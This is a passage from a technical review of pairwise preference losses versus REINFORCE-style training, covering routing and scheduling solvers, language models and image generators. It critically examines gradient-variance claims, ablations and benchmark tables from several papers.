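The comparison is also cleanest in the first batch, where both runs can start from the same network. The networks differ after one update, so by the fifth batch the variances are measured on different policies. Part of the later gap could reflect differences in how fast each policy became more certain or its tours became more alike.

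Five updates are 0.0016% of the training run. Most of the noise that matters for the final solver arises later, when tours differ by small amounts, margins are no longer zero and the sigmoid starts to weight some pairs more than others. No published variance measurements cover that stage.

Fan and colleagues report no mean gradients and therefore no noise-to-signal ratios. They also give no error bars. In the reproducibility checklist, they attribute this to the computation required and state that the paper contains no new theoretical results. In the appendix, they call the link between the pairwise form and lower variance a "theoretical insight", but they derive the two gradients without deriving or bounding the variance of either.

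### Training speed and solution quality

The training curves are better evidence that the pairwise loss helps. Fan and colleagues trained the WE-CA network with each loss on 100-city problems with two objectives and tracked its performance on validation problems. After 100 epochs with the pairwise loss, the network performed about as well as after 200 epochs with REINFORCE. The POCCO-W network showed a similar improvement.

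A twofold speed-up is valuable but far smaller than the variance ratio of 100,000. We would expect this mismatch if most of the variance gap is a difference in gradient scale, because Adam cancels constant factors. The speed-up could come from less noise later in training, the change of target, the mild entropy bonus in the pairwise loss, or a learning rate that happens to suit one loss better, and the curves aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

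POCCO's learning rate is 0.0003 and WE-CA's original rate is 0.0001. Fan and colleagues don't state which rate they used for the REINFORCE curves or whether they tuned it for each loss. If REINFORCE ran at the lower rate, the threefold difference in step size under Adam could produce much of a twofold difference in speed.

In the benchmark tables, the hypervolumes for WE-CA on three standard test problems with 100, 150 and 200 cities match those that Chen and colleagues published for their own model to four decimal places, both with and without extra search at test time. Fan and colleagues probably reused that model or its results. If so, the comparisons between POCCO-W and WE-CA measure the combined effect of the new loss, the extra block, a higher learning rate and a wider range of network preferences.

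One ablation removes the extra block and keeps the pairwise loss. The measure is how much longer the weighted tours are than those from LKH, a strong conventional solver, for three weight vectors on 100-city problems. Each network solved several reflected copies of every map and kept the best tour.

| Network and training | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WE-CA, REINFORCE | 0.64% | 1.10% | 0.61% |
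| Pairwise loss, no extra block | 0.44% | 0.89% | 0.46% |
| POCCO-W, pairwise loss and extra block | 0.25% | 0.79% | 0.24% |
| POMO, one model per weight vector | 0.03% | 0.77% | 0.39% |

The pairwise loss removed between a fifth and a third of WE-CA's shortfall, unless some of that improvement came from the other settings. POMO, which trains with REINFORCE, came closer to LKH than POCCO-W did for two of the three weight vectors. It had the advantage of a separate model for each subproblem, but its results show that a solver can get within 0.03% of LKH despite the noise in REINFORCE.

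The results with DPO are another reason not to equate a pairwise loss with good training. Fan and colleagues trained the POCCO-W network with DPO, using the network from the previous epoch as the reference model. On 100-city problems, the hypervolume was 0.7030, compared with 0.7055 for their own loss and 0.7034 for WE-CA with REINFORCE. On 20-city problems, DPO beat their loss by 0.0001. Training with DPO took 122 hours instead of 36. DPO's gradient uses the same kind of score differences and also has a bounded pair weight, yet the larger POCCO-W network trained with DPO did no better on 100 cities than the smaller WE-CA network trained with REINFORCE.

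Hypervolume also depended on the temperature β. It peaked at a β of about 3.5 on three two-objective problems and fell sharply at β = 5 on knapsack problems with 100 items. Adam cancels β as a multiplier of the loss, so this sensitivity must come from β's other role, setting how quickly a pair's weight fades as the margin grows. This is evidence that the shape of the pair weight affects training, but it doesn't show that the effect works through variance.

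*WeCon* (Wu, 2026), a later paper on the same problems, argues that randomly sampled preference pairs are often uninformative and make training inefficient. A batch full of such pairs can have low gradient variance and still do little to improve the network.

### How to measure the difference fairly

A fair test would start by freezing one network and sampling tours from it. Both losses should then use the same maps, weight vectors and tours, so the two gradients differ only in how they weight the scores. Repeating this with fresh tours for the same maps gives the sampling noise within maps. Repeating it with fresh maps and weight vectors gives the total variance during training. The test should cover networks from the start of training, partway through and near the end.

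The main result should be the noise-to-signal ratio, which requires an accurate estimate of the mean gradient's squared length. Splitting the R sampled gradients into two independent halves and taking the dot product of their averages gives an unbiased estimate, because the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other. Squaring the length of the average of all R gradients adds V/R to the estimate on average, where V is the gradient variance. If the true ratio is 1,000 and R is 100, the added noise is ten times the signal, and the estimated ratio comes out at about 91.

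A series of estimators, each adding a single change to the one before, could show which change is responsible for a difference between two losses, whereas comparing only the two losses can't. All the estimators in the series use the same score differences.

| Weight on each pair's score difference | What the change adds |
|---|---|
| Reward gap | Nothing yet: this is leave-one-out REINFORCE |
| Reward gap divided by the group's standard deviation | Equal scale across maps |
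| Sign of the reward gap | Protection from outliers, loss of gap sizes |
| Sign times the sigmoid factor | Less weight on pairs in the right order |
| The same, with each score divided by its number of steps | Length normalisation |

If β is increased to compensate for the division, the last change should affect the noise-to-signal ratio only in problems such as vehicle routing, where solutions differ in length.

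The test should also report the angle between each mean gradient and the gradient of the expected reward, because even a precise estimate of a different gradient may not shorten tours. The same split into halves works for estimating the dot products used to compute this angle.

None of this requires much computing, since a thousand batches of 64 maps amount to about two-thirds of one POCCO epoch and both losses can share the sampled tours. Fan and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could run the measurement on the original solver. If the scale estimate is right, an untrained network should show a large gap in raw variance and almost none in the noise-to-signal ratio.

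Training runs would then be needed to test whether any remaining difference matters. Each loss needs its own tuned learning rate and several random seeds, with the same number of sampled tours for every loss. Adding the rank-based version of REINFORCE would be especially informative, because it keeps the sign and drops the sigmoid.

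## Training speed and solution quality in combinatorial optimisation

Gradient variance in the first five batches is weak evidence of how well a finished solver performs. Pan and colleagues ran the broadest set of complete training comparisons, replacing REINFORCE with their pairwise loss in nine published solvers and mostly keeping the original settings. Besides the travelling-salesman problem (TSP), they tested capacitated vehicle routing (CVRP), where vehicles with limited capacity serve customers from a depot, and flow-shop scheduling, where jobs pass through several stages of parallel machines and the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible.

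### Replacing REINFORCE in published solvers

The pairwise loss converged 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than REINFORCE in POMO and two related solvers, Sym-NCO and Pointerformer. Fan and colleagues found a similar, twofold speed-up. For POMO and Sym-NCO, 80 epochs with the pairwise loss gave about the same solution quality as 200 with REINFORCE. MatNet, a scheduling solver, and DIMES, which handles TSPs with up to 10,000 cities, needed 60–70% as many epochs with the pairwise loss as with REINFORCE.

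In a longer POMO run on 100-city tours, the pairwise loss reached an average tour length of 7.785 at epoch 400, while REINFORCE needed up to 1,600 epochs to match it. At about nine minutes per epoch, the pairwise loss takes 60 hours and REINFORCE up to 240. The ratio is larger here because both learning curves have nearly flattened, so a tiny difference in length corresponds to hundreds of epochs.

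The table shows the gap in solution quality between the fully trained solvers and a strong conventional solver. The last column gives the function that the pairwise loss applied to the margin.

| Solver | Problem | REINFORCE | Pairwise loss | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model | TSP, 20 | 0.28% | 0.33% | Sigmoid |
| Attention Model | TSP, 100 | 3.40% | 2.86% | Sigmoid |
| Attention Model | CVRP, 20 | 4.40% | 4.60% | Sigmoid |
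| Attention Model | CVRP, 100 | 7.69% | 6.82% | Sigmoid |
| Pointerformer | TSP, 100 | 0.15% | 0.06% | Sigmoid |
| Sym-NCO | TSP, 100 | 0.39% | 0.28% | Sigmoid |
| Sym-NCO | CVRP, 100 | 2.07% | 1.88% | Exponential |
| POMO | TSP, 100 | 0.15% | 0.07% | Sigmoid |
| POMO | CVRP, 100 | 1.76% | 1.37% | Exponential |
| DIMES, greedy | TSP, 1,000 | 14.96% | 13.39% | Exponential |
| DIMES, tree search | TSP, 1,000 | 5.10% | 5.23% | Exponential |

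Halving POMO's gap on 100-city tours shortens the average tour by only about 0.006 units. The effect on scheduling was also modest, with MatNet's average finishing time for 100 jobs falling from 91.5 to 91.1.

REINFORCE did slightly better than the pairwise loss in three rows: the Attention Model on the 20-node problems, and DIMES with tree search on 1,000 cities. The pairwise loss had improved DIMES's greedy solutions, but with tree search much of the solution quality comes from the search, so a better network matters less. These are small differences between single reported averages, so they could be due to chance.

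The Attention Model rows are also a poor test of the loss itself. That solver normally samples one solution per instance and takes its baseline from an earlier version of the network. For the pairwise loss, Pan and colleagues sampled 16 solutions for each of 32 instances. Leave-one-out REINFORCE could have used the same 16 solutions, so some of the improvement may come from the extra samples rather than the loss. The POMO comparison is a better test because both losses compare many solutions to the same instance.

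Tuning may also have favoured the pairwise loss. The search over its parameter β covered seven values from 0.005 to 2 for each combination of problem and solver, and REINFORCE has no equivalent parameter. The paper lists a single learning rate for each solver and describes no separate search for REINFORCE. Still, the pairwise loss did better than REINFORCE with several different networks.

### Much of the improvement came without a sigmoid

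The rows marked "exponential" best indicate which part of the loss helps. As shown earlier, the exponential function turns the pairwise loss into REINFORCE with a group baseline, applied to each solution's rank instead of its length. When POMO improves from 1.76% to 1.37% on vehicle routing, the comparison is therefore between two forms of REINFORCE, as it is for MatNet and DIMES.

The sigmoid can't have contributed to these improvements. Centring can't explain POMO's improvement either, because POMO already subtracts the group mean. POMO's baseline also compares solutions within an instance, which Zhang and colleagues credit for the more stable signal in preference training. This leaves the use of ranks instead of lengths as the explanation, unless the result comes from differences in tuning.

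Ranks probably account for most of the improvement on 100-city tours as well. Those runs used the sigmoid, but with β = 0.05, so the pair weight changed slowly with the margin.

Pan and colleagues did find some benefit from the sigmoid, which the Bradley-Terry model uses. On 100-city tours, Bradley-Terry did better than the exponential, the Thurstone model and the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings by repeatedly choosing the best remaining item. But they report that the exponential works better on larger or harder problems, where they think it is better at avoiding poor local optima. The sigmoid's value therefore depends on the problem, and this comparison can't show whether it helped by reducing noise or by encouraging exploration.

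The paper's explanation of β doesn't fit all its settings. Its stated reason for setting β to 2 for DIMES is that this solver needs more exploration. But DIMES used the exponential function, and with that function β only rescales the loss, as noted earlier. The β values of 1 and 1.5 for MatNet raise the same problem.

The entropy measurements are more convincing for the sigmoid version. Pan and colleagues added up the entropy of every step in a tour and found that, early in training, the total was significantly higher with the pairwise loss than with REINFORCE. A solver can have high entropy because it has learned little, but here the solver trained with the pairwise loss also learned faster. They didn't test whether the extra entropy caused the faster learning.

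The network also gave the shorter of two tours the higher probability more often after pairwise training. That is close to what the loss directly trains, so it's weak evidence of a better solver.

### Shrinking advantages and noisy returns

The two main explanations of why the pairwise loss helps seem to contradict each other. According to Pan and colleagues, REINFORCE's advantages become so small that learning stalls, whereas according to Fan and colleagues, its returns vary so much that the gradient becomes noisy.

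Fan's measurements come from the first five batches of training, when tours are close to random and their lengths differ widely, whereas Pan's argument concerns a later stage, when the solver's tours are all nearly optimal.

*Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show how large this change can be. In the pairs of 1,000-city tours sampled by its solver, ECO, the winner was on average 0.22% shorter than the loser, or 0.056 units for tours of about 25 units. By the earlier estimate, two random tours of this size differ by about 7.7 units on average. If the scores stayed the same size, REINFORCE's pair weights would shrink about 140-fold between these two stages, and their contribution to the gradient variance about 19,000-fold.

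With plain gradient descent, a learning rate that is safe for gaps of 7.7 would make hardly any progress at 0.056. A pair weight based on the sign of the gap has the same size for both gaps while the margin is near zero, so it corrects both the large early updates and the small late ones, which result from the units of the reward. The wider spread of weights that Pan and colleagues plotted for trained solvers is partly the same effect.

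Dividing by the group's standard deviation would also keep the scale constant, and Adam already compensates for much of a slow change in scale. The sign has a more lasting effect on the balance between maps in the same batch, which Adam can't correct.

Equal weights keep the solver learning on maps it has nearly mastered, but they also let near ties influence training more. Xu and colleagues report that pairwise losses without a reference model became more sensitive to label noise late in training, as the gaps narrowed. The labels here come from computed tour lengths and are never wrong, so the noise presumably comes from orderings that the network can't predict from the map. Ignoring the size of the gap fixes the scale, but it may not lower the noise-to-signal ratio late in training, when Pan's argument matters most.

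Xu and colleagues also argue that narrow gaps in tour length make DPO's gradient vanish, so they use local search to improve some sampled tours and widen the gaps. But DPO's pair weight depends on the log-likelihoods, not on these gaps.

| Share of pairs from local search | Average gap within a pair | Distance from optimal, 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22% | 9.55% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 6.21% |
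| 30% | 1.87% | 4.84% |
| 50% | 2.19% | 4.92% |
| 100% | 3.04% | 5.37% |

The widest gaps didn't give the best solver. The improvement more likely comes from the loss training the network to imitate tours found by local search, which are better than the network's own.

Pan and colleagues used local search in a similar way at the end of training. This lowered POMO's gap from 0.07% to 0.03% on 100-city tours and from 1.37% to 1.19% on vehicle routing. They did not do a matching fine-tuning run with REINFORCE.

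### BOPO and the best solution in the group

Every pair in *BOPO* includes the best sampled solution. For a 100-city map, it samples 255 tours and adds the greedy tour, which takes the most probable city at every step. It sorts all 256 by length, keeps 16 at evenly spaced ranks, starting with the best, and pairs the best with each of the other 15. It uses a length-normalised margin and replaces β with the ratio of the two tour lengths.

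BOPO came within 0.04% of optimal on 100-city maps and POMO within 0.14%, when each solver kept the best tour from many starting cities and eight transformed copies of the map. BOPO trained for 700 epochs and POMO for 2,000, but BOPO sampled 256 tours per map and POMO normally samples 100. If their epochs contain equally many maps, BOPO sampled about 90% as many tours in total, which removes most of the apparent saving from fewer epochs. BOPO still computes gradients for far fewer tours.

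BOPO also beat SLIM, which is trained to imitate only the best sampled solution. On 100-city tours, SLIM's gap was 1.17%. On Taillard's job-shop benchmark, with the same network and 128 samples per problem, BOPO's gap was 8.2% and SLIM's was 10.7%. Learning from the worse solutions as well helped in these experiments.

Tests on a second job-shop benchmark suggest that the choice of solutions matters more than the reward ratio in the loss. Pairing the best solution with each of the others gave a gap of 13.3%, compared with 14.1% for the same number of pairs drawn from all combinations. Without the greedy solution, the gap was 14.4%. In a separate test, removing the ratio only raised the gap from 13.8% to 14.1%, while DPO gave 14.5%.

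The most relevant ablation asks whether REINFORCE would do as well with the same selected samples.

| Training method | Gap on 50-city tours |
|---|---|
| POMO | 0.042% |
| POMO's loss on BOPO's selected tours | 0.081% |
| BOPO, 50 sampled tours per map | 0.009% |
| BOPO, 128 sampled tours per map | 0.009% |

BOPO's advantage remained when it sampled only as many tours as POMO, so extra sampling can't explain it. *BOPO* attributes the result to pairwise learning. But the second row also changes how the loss weights tours. With eight selected tours, POMO's loss weights each one by its distance from their average length, while BOPO's gives the best tour a weight of about +1 and each of the others about −1/7.

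REINFORCE can produce those weights too. If the reward is 1 for the best of the eight tours and 0 for the rest, the advantages are 7/8 and −1/8, which are in the same proportion. BOPO's sigmoid changes this little. For two 50-city tours with a total margin of 10, the margin per step is 0.2 and the sigmoid factor is about 0.45 instead of 0.5. The ablation therefore shows that this selection works better with BOPO's weights than with POMO's. Isolating the effect of the pairwise loss would require a REINFORCE run with the best-of-group reward.

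The greedy tour may also explain why the selection made POMO worse. REINFORCE's baseline requires the score to average to zero, but the greedy tour's score doesn't, because the tour isn't a random sample from the policy.

*UCPO* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends BOPO's pairs to routing with constraints such as delivery time windows. It ranks every valid route above every invalid one, so comparing the two doesn't require a weight for lateness relative to distance. REINFORCE needs such a weight if it adds penalties to the reward. Avoiding the weight in these comparisons is a reason to use them even if they don't reduce gradient noise. UCPO still uses penalty weights to rank invalid routes and to scale some pairs. It fine-tunes existing solvers with as little as 1% of the original training budget.

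### Comparisons with stronger forms of REINFORCE

Several 2026 studies test REINFORCE with other weights. The baseline method in *Stabilized Best-of-K Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Jolly and Xavier, 2026) is Leader Reward, a version of POMO that divides every advantage except the best tour's by 40. In the last two phases of training, Leader Reward uses only the best tour.

Over three runs, the Leader Reward solvers averaged a tour length of 7.7662 on 100-city problems, about 0.02% above the optimum of 7.765. This gap is smaller than the 0.07% reported by Pan and colleagues and the 0.04% for BOPO, although Leader Reward trained for longer (3,050 epochs) and the test maps differed. A pairwise loss is evidently not necessary to reach this quality.

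A centred signal is not necessary either. Leader Reward's weights sum to almost the whole advantage of the best tour, rather than to zero. SLIM's weights don't sum to zero either, but SLIM keeps imitating one tour even when all the tours are equally long, whereas Leader Reward's update fades.

Jolly and Xavier also tried standardised weights based on ranks and the gaps between them, designed for solvers that keep the best of eight samples. These weights gave shorter tours with eight samples (7.7944 against 7.8136) but slightly longer ones with a single sample. Most of the results for POMO and BOPO are for the best of many attempts, so a loss that emphasises the best tour may do well on them even if its gradient is no less noisy.

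*SSPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the retailer JD.com, compared BOPO with leave-one-out REINFORCE. All methods used the same network, starting parameters and group size of 256. The facility-location results are relative to the best method tested.

| Training method | TSP, 100 cities | Facility location |
|---|---|---|
| POMO | 1.04% | 7.34% |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | 1.32% | 2.64% |
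| BOPO | 0.48% | 7.31% |
| SSPO | 0.40% | 0% |

BOPO won clearly on tours but lost clearly on facility location. Li and colleagues suggest that the best sampled tour is a useful guide because sampled tours share many edges, while good facility plans can be very different from one another. With 256 samples, POMO's group mean and the leave-one-out baseline produce advantages that differ only by a factor of 255/256, so those runs should have done about equally well if the baseline were the only difference between them. But their facility location results in the table are 4.7 points apart, so chance or some other difference in training must have had a large effect. The same uncertainty applies to BOPO's poor result on that problem.

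SSPO keeps the REINFORCE loss and gives structurally different solutions more weight in the baseline. It did better than BOPO in five of six settings. Li and colleagues attribute this to lower variance, arguing that a baseline built from correlated samples is less effective. However, independent samples from one policy on a fixed problem have uncorrelated costs, and by their formula, unequal weights can then only raise the baseline's variance. The weights also depend on the solution being scored, so the baseline is no longer independent of that solution's score and can change the mean gradient, which may be why SSPO does better.

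Sepúlveda and Ruz (2026), in *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, tested whether normalising rewards is enough. On 100-city tours, GRPO reached an average length of 8.20 after 100 epochs and POMO reached 8.48, but GRPO made about eight updates per batch and POMO made one. After 800 epochs, which gave it about as many updates as GRPO, POMO reached 8.07. It also did better on vehicle routing, with 16.51 against GRPO's 16.78. Matching the updates gave POMO eight times as many maps, so it improved more per update but less per map than GRPO.

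The pairwise method tested was the one by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, which weights pairs by the full reward gap. It reached 8.41 on tours but varied much more between its two runs on vehicle routing. This instability is not evidence against a Bradley-Terry loss, because the method uses neither the sign of the reward gap nor a sigmoid, and it sampled only two solutions per problem while GRPO and POMO sampled four.

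REINFORCE with a greedy baseline collapsed on 100-city tours. The average tour length fell to 9.8 in the first epoch, then returned to about 52, the level of random tours. Sepúlveda and Ruz call this a structural weakness, but the Attention Model results of Pan and colleagues show that a baseline from an earlier solver can work at this size. The collapse may happen because greedy tours are usually shorter than sampled ones, so most samples get a negative advantage and training makes them less likely.

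Xu and colleagues provide a final comparison on 1,000-city tours. Each method started from the same supervised training and used the same network.

| Training method | Gap | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.84% | 10.2 hours |
| PPO | 4.88% | 34.5 hours |
| Pairwise loss without a reference model | 5.31% | 10.0 hours |

DPO and PPO produced equally good solvers, to within the uncertainty of about 0.05 points in DPO's result. The plain pairwise loss did worse than PPO, so comparing solutions in pairs was not enough to improve quality here. DPO trained much faster, but a simpler explanation than lower variance is that ECO generates a large batch of tours and then trains on the stored pairs for a while, whereas PPO has to keep stopping to sample new tours.

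## Comparisons on language models and image generators

Routing solvers usually learn from scratch, but language models and image generators already produce plausible answers when reinforcement learning starts. Developers also often train them with GRPO, which subtracts a group baseline. A pairwise loss therefore has less to improve, and any benefit has to come from the sign, the sigmoid or the choice of pairs.

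### Variance after pretraining

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that pretraining makes gradient variance a smaller problem. PPO reduces the variance of its gradient but introduces some bias. They considered this a poor tradeoff for a model that already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, and in their tests REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline did better than PPO.

Under the logit approximation used earlier, the expected squared score of one step is 1 − Σ π(v)². This is close to 1 for an untrained solver with many cities left, but about 0.02 for a language model that gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%. A 1,000-token answer made of such steps has an expected squared score of about 20, not much more than the 15.5 for an untrained solver's 20-city tour.

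The same arithmetic gives 200 for a 10,000-token answer, so long reasoning brings back much of the noise that pretraining removed. Ahmadian and colleagues worked with short summaries and chat replies. Later measurements are mixed. Zhou and colleagues measured smaller gradient errors for better models, which supports the argument. But the gradients in *Variance-Aware Baselines* were mostly noise even with the best baseline, and some of Li, Xu and colleagues' long reasoning runs collapsed.

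### Ranks instead of reward-model scores

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's loss and changes only the reward signal. It gives the best answer in a group an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between. The method preserves the order of the answers and has no sigmoid, so it is the language-model counterpart of the rank-based REINFORCE that Pan and colleagues obtained with the exponential function.

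The case for using ranks is stronger here than in routing because the scores for summaries and chat replies come from a reward model trained on pairwise choices. Such a model may rank two answers correctly but give an inaccurate difference between their scores.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation, chat and instruction following, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. The average reward was higher with ranks than with GRPO throughout training. With ranks, the 8-billion-parameter model matched the best validation reward that GRPO reached in 200 steps after 100 steps on summarisation and 125 on chat.

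GPT-5 also compared answers from the two methods at matching steps. Averaged over eight checkpoints and three sampling settings, the rank-trained 8-billion-parameter model won about 57% of comparisons on summaries and 53% on chat. Its advantage was clear on summaries but slight on chat, where individual results went as low as 46%.

The paper's theory does not attribute the faster training to lower variance. It predicts more noise, by a factor of

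4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

for a group of G answers. This is 1.71 for groups of eight and 4 for groups of two. Choi and colleagues describe it as a larger gradient norm with higher variance in small groups, but the factor is just the mean squared advantage, which GRPO's normalisation fixes at 1. If the rewards in a group of eight happen to be evenly spaced, GRPO and the rank method produce gradients in exactly the same direction, and the rank gradient is 1.31 times as long. Spacing the ranks between −1.53 and 1.53 would have removed the difference.

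Adam may not cancel this factor of 1.31 as it normally would, because the training objective also includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the factor scales only the reward part. If both methods used the same penalty coefficient, the rank method had a weaker penalty relative to its reward. Choi and colleagues report that the rank method drifts faster, and some of that extra speed could come from the weaker penalty. A run with rescaled ranks would show how much.

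In another theorem, the rank gradient stays bounded as the group size G grows, while the bound for GRPO grows with √(log G). This difference arises because the GRPO bound is loose. GRPO's advantages have a mean square of 1, so their mean absolute value can't exceed 1. If each answer's vector has length at most C before it is multiplied by the advantage, GRPO's gradient also has length at most C, whatever the group size.

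### The same scores turned into win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, ran a control that comes close to the missing rescaled run. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. One version used scores from the reward model UnifiedReward. Another used the same scores to compare every pair of images in a group, then rewarded each image with its share of wins. The full method used win rates from a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which takes two images as input together.

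The benchmarks measure how well the images match their prompts. The last row gives results for the full method with 10% of the judge's decisions flipped at random.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |
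| Pairwise judge, 10% flipped | 67.92 | 70.12 |

Turning scores into win rates accounts for 0.70 of the full method's 5.84-point gain over score training on UniGenBench, and for 0.85 of its 3.25-point gain on GenEval. The rest came with the change of judge. So most of the improvement reflects better information about the images, which REINFORCE could also use. The table has no error bars for the smaller gains from win rates.

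Wang and colleagues emphasize stability more. When they trained on UnifiedReward scores, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style while the reward kept rising. Training on win rates from the same scores greatly reduced this drift. They attribute the drift to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which turns tiny score differences between similar images into large advantages, an effect they call "illusory advantage".

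However, win rates can't remove that amplification. Eight images with distinct scores always have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether the scores differ by 0.001 or by 10. GRPO then divides these by their own standard deviation, so the advantages always run from −1.53 to 1.53. Win rates do change the spacing within the group, so an image with an unusually high score no longer gets an unusually large weight. The reduced drift is more likely due to this limit on the weight an image can get when a flaw in the reward model inflates its score.

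The test with flipped decisions is encouraging but mild, because the flips are independent and partly cancel in an image's win rate. The errors of a judge that consistently favors dark images would not cancel this way.

Pairwise judging also takes more time. With eight images per prompt, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with 16 images it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

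### Groups of two

*It Takes Two*, by Wu and colleagues, reduces GRPO to groups of two answers, the smallest possible size. With 0/1 rewards, the advantages are +1 and −1 if one answer is right and the other wrong, and zero otherwise. The paper compares groups of two with groups of 16 on mathematics problems, using 0.15 million generated answers for the groups of two and 1.2 million for the groups of 16.

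The table averages each model's accuracy over five benchmarks, counting single attempts.

| Model and training problems | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, 2 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 and 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 and 9.3 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 and 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 and 13.3 |
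| Qwen 7B, DAPO | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 and 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues summarise this as 98.1% of the performance for 21% of the training time, but much of that performance was there before training. Groups of two still achieved about 94% of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy that groups of 16 did, with an eighth of the answers.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the error formula of Gong and colleagues, in which groups of two are a poor choice, because the formula compares group sizes for the same total number of answers. With the constants for GSM8K, groups of two have 73% more error than the best size, which is a real disadvantage but much smaller than the eightfold difference in answers. Accuracy also tends to level off during training, so the last few points can take up most of the budget. The experiment shows that training with groups of 16 used more answers than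 necessary for most of the improvement, but not that pairs are the most efficient group size.

Pairs do waste many answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO* give the rate in closed form: in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the chance that a group contains no contrast between right and wrong answers is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the model's success rate on the prompt. At a success rate of 5%, 90% of pairs teach nothing, compared with 44% of groups of 16. The comparison flatters large groups, because 16 answers also make eight pairs. The chance that at least one of the eight has a right and a wrong answer is 55%, almost the same as the 56% for the single large group. Wu and colleagues make a similar argument for difficult questions: with the same total number of answers, splitting them into pairs doesn't lower the chance of finding a correct one.

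Group size also changes what GRPO optimises. In a pair, dividing by the standard deviation only multiplies every useful update by the same constant, so the average weight on a prompt is proportional to p(1 − p), as it would be when optimising the plain success rate. In large groups, the weight is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A prompt with a 10% success rate therefore gets 36% as much weight as one with a 50% success rate with pairs, and 60% as much with large groups. As group size increases, the weight approaches its limit more slowly on hard prompts. By the approximation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, a group needs about 10 answers to come within 5% of the limit at a 50% success rate, and about 28 at 10%.

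The proposed explanation for why pairs work is less convincing. Wu and colleagues treat the wrong answer's score as a control variate, a noisy quantity subtracted from another to cancel some of its noise. This requires the scores of right and wrong answers to be positively correlated. For a given prompt, the model samples its answers independently, so the covariance of their scores is zero. Differences between prompts don't generally create a positive correlation either. The scores for each prompt average to zero, so the mean score of the right answers points in the opposite direction from that of the wrong ones. If every prompt has the same success rate, the covariance across prompts therefore can't be positive.

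Centring is enough to explain the benefit, and groups of 16 are centred too. Wu and colleagues also suggest that GRPO may be ineffective when training starts from scratch, where they expect no useful correlation. POMO is a counterexample, since it learns to solve routing problems from scratch with a group baseline.

These experiments don't test a Bradley-Terry loss, because two-sample GRPO has no sigmoid and the 0/1 rewards make the sign irrelevant.

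### Online DPO against GRPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the loss more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and with GRPO, on mathematics problems with checkable answers and on real user requests. The paper's GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by answer length. It also uses fresh samples for every update, so it is REINFORCE with a group baseline.

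Offline DPO generated all its answers before training. Online DPO generated new answers after every update, and semi-online DPO refreshed the generating model every 5, 10 or 100 updates. For mathematics, each pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. For user requests, each pair combined the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

| Training method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
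|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval answers in this table and GPT-4o the Arena-Hard answers.

On MATH-500, online DPO and GRPO are 0.6 points apart, with standard errors of about 1.2. With 0/1 rewards, the main remaining differences between them are the sigmoid, the reference model and DPO's use of a single pair from each group. None of these produced a measurable advantage. Using one pair should add more noise than using the whole group. The sigmoid might have compensated for that noise, or the noise might not have mattered by the end of training, but we can't tell which from final accuracy.

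On user requests, where the reward model gives continuous scores, online DPO beat GRPO by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 3.9 on Arena-Hard. The methods differed in the answers they used as well as in the loss. Online DPO trained only on the best and worst answers, which avoids near ties, while GRPO trained on every answer in the group. Restricting GRPO to the same two answers would have separated the effect of selection from that of the loss.

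Lanchantin and colleagues describe reduced noise as an advantage of DPO, since the relation between two answers at the optimum follows from the data without a noisy reward estimate. This advantage concerns the target of the loss. The DPO gradient still depends on which answers the model sampled, and the benchmark results don't measure how much that gradient varies. They also acknowledge that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward.

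Whether the training answers came from the current model or an earlier version of it mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Moving from offline to online DPO added 5.0 points on MATH-500 and 29.9 on AlpacaEval. Offline DPO keeps training the model on the earlier version's answers, including mistakes the model no longer makes. Comparing offline DPO with GRPO would therefore mix the effect of the loss with that of stale data and make the pairwise loss look worse than it is.

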